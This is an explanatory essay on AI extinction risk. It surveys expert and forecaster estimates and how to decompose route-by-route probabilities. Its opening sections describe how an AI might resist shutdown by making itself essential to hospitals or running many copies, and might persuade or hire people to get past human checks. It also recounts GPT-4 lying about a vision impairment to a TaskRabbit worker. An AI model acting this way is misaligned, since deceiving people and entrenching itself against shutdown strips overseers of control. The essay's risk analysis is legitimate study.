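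Shutting down an AI after a break-in could also be harder than cutting the power to one building, because copies might be running on many computers or a hospital might depend on the same system. Hendrycks suggests that an AI trying to preserve itself could deliberately make itself essential to services like hospitals. A kill switch would work better if someone tested it regularly and essential services could continue without the AI.

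### Persuading and hiring people

An AI might not need to break through a boundary if it could persuade someone to let it through. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with a language model, which tried to change their minds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied political conversations between 19 models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training the models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make the models less accurate.

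AI can be as persuasive with falsehoods as with facts. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) found that the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at steering quiz-takers towards both right and wrong answers than people who earned bonuses for doing so. Changing someone's answer in a quiz is much easier than convincing an officer to release a weapon against training, orders and probably conscience. These studies are more relevant to decisions that look harmless, such as approving a software update or a new power line.

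AI can also pay people. In a 2023 safety test before the release of GPT-4, the model asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped. Researchers had assisted the model with the task. Since then, hiring has become easier to automate. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical errands.

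People may not realise what their work is for. Two women who smeared a nerve agent on Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at a Malaysian airport in 2017 said they thought they were taking part in a television prank. An AI could divide a project into jobs that each looked ordinary. Building an industry this way would be far harder than arranging one murder, because thousands of suppliers, inspectors and neighbours could ask questions.

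How much protection people provide depends on whether an AI needs anyone at all or one person in particular. Suppose it asked 1,000 people to do something, and each had a 0.5% chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one agreed would be

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

If the task instead needed two particular people to agree, each with the same 0.5% chance and deciding independently, the chance that both would agree is only 1 in 40,000. Requiring two people to approve a dangerous step is therefore a powerful safeguard against persuasion. It is much weaker if both rely on the same AI for advice, because one lie could then persuade them both.

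## How likely do experts and forecasters think AI-caused extinction is?

Many researchers and forecasters have estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction, although nobody can calculate whether people will stop in time. Their estimates range from well under 1% to over 95%, partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they have answered different questions. Several of the best-known figures, for example, cover other outcomes as well as extinction.

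### What AI researchers said in 2023

The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences in the previous year. Many of them answered one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

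| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

In another question, respondents assumed that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% probability among five possible outcomes. The median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. The widely quoted finding that 38 to 51% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something as bad comes from all four questions.

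None of these questions was about extinction alone. Someone who answered 5% might have expected people to survive but be disempowered in three-quarters of those cases, which would make their estimate for extinction 1.25%.

The first two rows of the table are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet it received higher estimates. Different people answered each question, but with groups this large, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the means. The estimates were probably higher because naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

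Wording can change answers far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite research in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked, roughly the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. The graduates gave much lower estimates when the question included the odds of other rare events. AI researchers may be less affected by wording, since they have more mathematical training and many have already thought about the subject.

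The survey is now partly out of date. Its respondents expected AI to need about 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems, but as Binder notes, AI had already produced original proofs on some of them by August 2026. Faster progress might not have made the respondents more worried about extinction. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but the median estimates for extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5% and 10%.

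### Experts against superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about near-term political and economic events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts discussed threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if 5,000 people or fewer were left, according to *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023). This is a looser definition than the death of every human, because 5,000 people living near one another could recover.

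Grace and colleagues report the tournament's median estimates for AI-caused extinction by 2100 in the 2025 journal version of their survey. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among experts on existential risk in general. Few AI experts took part, so the true median for AI experts could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 10%.

Participants in the tournament also estimated the chance of a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of humanity within five years. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.1% chance of one caused by AI, and AI experts gave 12%. Superforecasters therefore considered extinction about a fifth as likely as such a catastrophe, and experts considered it a quarter as likely. Dividing one median by another gives only a rough comparison, but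 both groups evidently thought most AI catastrophes would leave survivors.

The institute later recruited 22 people to examine the disagreement together for weeks. The concerned group, all domain experts, began with a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. "Existential catastrophe" included a collapse lasting a million years as well as extinction.

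They searched for questions about the near future whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. The best question was whether independent evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants estimated that even the answer to this question would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm, and the concerned group gave 40%. Severe harm included outcomes such as a major fall in population, widespread misery or extinction. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how quickly AI could change the world. Cotra and Lee similarly disagree about how quickly AI could become self-sufficient.

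### What has changed by 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In May and June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' median forecasts for scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

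In September the institute also began publishing forecasts by leading AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares these forecasts with the experts' overall estimates.

| Estimated chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least about 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
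| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, median | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

None of these figures is for extinction. If extinction were a fifth to a quarter as likely as catastrophe, as in the 2022 forecasts, the experts' overall figure for 2100 would imply about a 1% chance of extinction, but the panel did not estimate this. The overall figure is lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in the tournament, but different people answered a differently worded question, so the drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

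The experts thought rapid AI progress would make a catastrophe more likely because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed partly about whether safeguards would work. Some doubted that a catastrophe would ever kill 10% of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

Superforecasters have raised their expectations of AI's importance. In summer 2025, they most often predicted that by 2040 AI would be as important as a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. By spring 2026, they most often predicted that it would be as important as a technology of the century, such as electricity, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

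Opinion about the pace of development may have shifted too. In 2023, 35% of the AI researchers in Grace's survey said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of respondents in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ, so the rise could be smaller than it looks.

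When a University College London team surveyed over 4,000 researchers, only 3% of those who named their greatest worry about AI chose an existential risk. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes that most researchers are not preoccupied with existential risk. This is compatible with Grace's results, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

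### One person's 10%

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in a post that AI "could kill all humans" and personally put the chance at over 10% within the next decade (quoted in Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). His statement was clearly about extinction, unlike most survey questions. His estimate is also far higher than those of the expert panel, which saw only a 2% chance of AI killing even a tenth of humanity by 2050. But it is one person's judgement, and his post gave no calculation that others could check.

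Such statements often change as people repeat them. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) changed Hubinger's "next decade" to "by 2030". The Forecasting Research Institute described Dario Amodei's 25% estimate as the chance of human extinction, although he had spoken of things going "really, really badly". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) refers to extinction in its title but quotes Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which people could survive.

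### Building an estimate for one route

None of these surveys or panels gives a separate figure for resource competition, predation or environmental change. A few individuals have made related estimates. Critch's 50% for extinction through industrial automation covers parts of all three routes. Greenblatt gives separate estimates for deaths from industrial expansion and deaths in the takeover itself, but both assume that a takeover happens. Ord's one in 1,000 for climate change covers warming from any source and includes permanent collapse as well as extinction.

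An estimate for a single route would need three probabilities:

P(extinction) = P(C) × P(F given C) × P(E given C and F)

C means the configuration for that route is in place by some date. F means an AI then takes over, or the system fails disastrously, for example by launching weapons by mistake. E means nobody survives.

Joe Carlsmith used a similar method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He multiplied six probabilities to reach about 5% by 2070, and later raised the estimate to over 10%. The final step counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so the estimate has the same ambiguity as the survey results.

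Here is an example for resource competition, using invented numbers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that self-sufficient AI exists by 2100, a 10% chance that it then takes over, and a 20% chance that nobody survives the takeover. The chance of extinction by this route is

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01, or 1%

Doubling any of the three factors would double the result, so the factor people are least sure about matters most. The ranges below are also invented.

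| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Chance of extinction if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient AI exists by 2100 | 20% | 50% | 80% | 0.4–1.6% |
| It takes over | 1% | 10% | 50% | 0.1–5% |
| Nobody survives | 5% | 20% | 80% | 0.25–4% |

With these ranges, the chance of takeover affects the result most, changing it by a factor of 50. Choosing all three high numbers gives 32%, while choosing all three low ones gives 0.01%. None of these numbers is outlandish on its own, which helps explain how informed people's estimates can differ by a factor of thousands.

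The factor that matters most could differ by route. For nuclear weapons, it would probably be the last one, the chance of killing the last survivors, because RAND found no plausible way for today's arsenals to do that. If two people agreed about everything else but one put that chance at one in 100 and the other at one in 10,000, their estimates of the risk of extinction by this route would differ a hundredfold.

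The factors are also correlated. People who hurry to automate industry are probably also worse at preventing a takeover, so treating the factors separately tends to make the danger look too small. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, people are careful, the three probabilities are 30%, 2% and 5%, and the chance of extinction is their product, 0.03%. In the other, people are reckless, the probabilities are 70%, 18% and 35%, and the chance is 4.4%. The average chance of extinction is about 2.2%. A forecaster who averaged each factor first would get 50%, 10% and 20%, which multiply to only 1%.

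Splitting the argument into many steps can have the same effect. Ten steps at 80% each give a combined chance of 11%, but at 95% each they give 60%. People who consider 80% a confident answer may not notice how low the product becomes. Leaving out a necessary step makes the result too high.

Adding the three routes' probabilities together could also overstate the risk, because one takeover could make all three possible. If each route had a 1% chance of being enough to cause extinction, the total could be anywhere from 1% to 3%. It would be better to estimate the chance of a takeover once and then ask whether any of the routes would kill the survivors.

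### No track record

Shendruk calls these estimates "a hunch with a percent sign". An airline can calculate the risk of a crash from a century of flights, but forecasters have no past AI-caused extinctions to calculate from. Shendruk quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no evidence or models that make their hunches about this risk better than anyone else's. According to Harford, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

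Forecasters do have a record on shorter-term questions, which includes some large errors about AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then, and experts had given 8.6%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress an average chance of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over the following months, with superforecasters underestimating progress the most and AI experts underestimating it less.

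The tournament gives little reason to trust the experts' higher estimates of extinction risk over the other group's lower ones. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions with known answers, and the more accurate participants did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. Someone who knows how fast AI will improve also may not know whether it would kill everyone.

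One response is to forecast smaller disasters, since people would survive to check the forecasts. The institute's experts gave a 62% chance, and its superforecasters 70%, that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion by 2050. They most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in vital infrastructure. Checking such forecasts could eventually show who understands AI accidents best, but it would provide limited evidence about extinction, because someone good at predicting power grid failures may know nothing about whether people in remote valleys would survive a catastrophe.

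AI forecasts have a similar limit. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI now matches or beats the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers don't yet know how well this holds for unusual ones. In the institute's project, four models' estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, a fivefold difference.

### Who answers

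Only 15% of the researchers Grace's team contacted took part. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, the results would overstate the field's concern. Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they could compare responded at similar rates, which rules out some kinds of bias. But they couldn't compare the opinions of people who answered with those of people who didn't. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part, according to *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a Scientific American article that objects to how the survey framed its questions.

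Estimates can differ tenfold depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University talk, which used a question similar to Grace's first one. The median answer before the event was around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers. In another 2026 survey, people who attended a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. People who choose to attend a talk about a danger, or to work on it, tend to think it is serious.

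Selection also affects the tournament. About 42% of its experts had attended meetings of effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This might have biased the experts, or worry about AI might have led them to both the movement and their jobs. Choosing researchers with no interest in the subject could instead mean surveying people who don't know the arguments. In one survey, only 21% of AI experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. Studying the arguments might have made them more worried, or they might have avoided the subject because they already found it unconvincing.

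### What the numbers are for

RAND doubts that such estimates help policymakers, and an example from Harford supports this. A maker of mainframe computers carefully predicted the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want that power in mainframes or laptops. Similarly, a government told that the chance of extinction is 5% would still not know whether to inspect chemical plants, guard weapons or limit automation.

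But a government that decides how much to spend on prevention is already assuming some probability of extinction. Stating even a rough number lets others criticize that assumption. Separate estimates for each route to extinction would be more useful, because they would show where precautions might do the most good. The panel's estimates for slow and rapid progress are a step toward that kind of detail. They don't prove that slowing AI down would reduce the danger by the difference between them, since a world where progress was slow for technical reasons could differ in many ways from one where governments had slowed it.

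In *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), Vojtech Kovarik and colleagues consider the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They argue that a mathematical model can test an argument for this hypothesis only if it includes the features of the world on which the argument depends, and each feature makes the model more complicated. A model simple enough to solve may therefore be unable to show the danger even if it is real.

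For example, a simulation of a robot collecting coins on a grid can't be used to test whether the robot's industry would ruin the air, because the simulation doesn't include air. The programmer could add a rule that everyone dies once the robot occupies half the squares, but that would just build the answer into the simulation. Kovarik and colleagues warn that current scientific methods may be unable to show whether the danger exists, so the lack of a convincing model is poor evidence of safety. They do not conclude that extinction is likely.

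That warning applies most strongly to a single model of everything from an AI's goals to the last human death. People can study some parts separately. Engineers can find out which repairs in a chip factory still need a person, and physicists can calculate how much waste heat the Earth can take. Such work would reduce the uncertainty in the first and last factors of a route-by-route estimate. The middle factor, whether an AI with that much power would take over, would remain mostly a matter of judgement.
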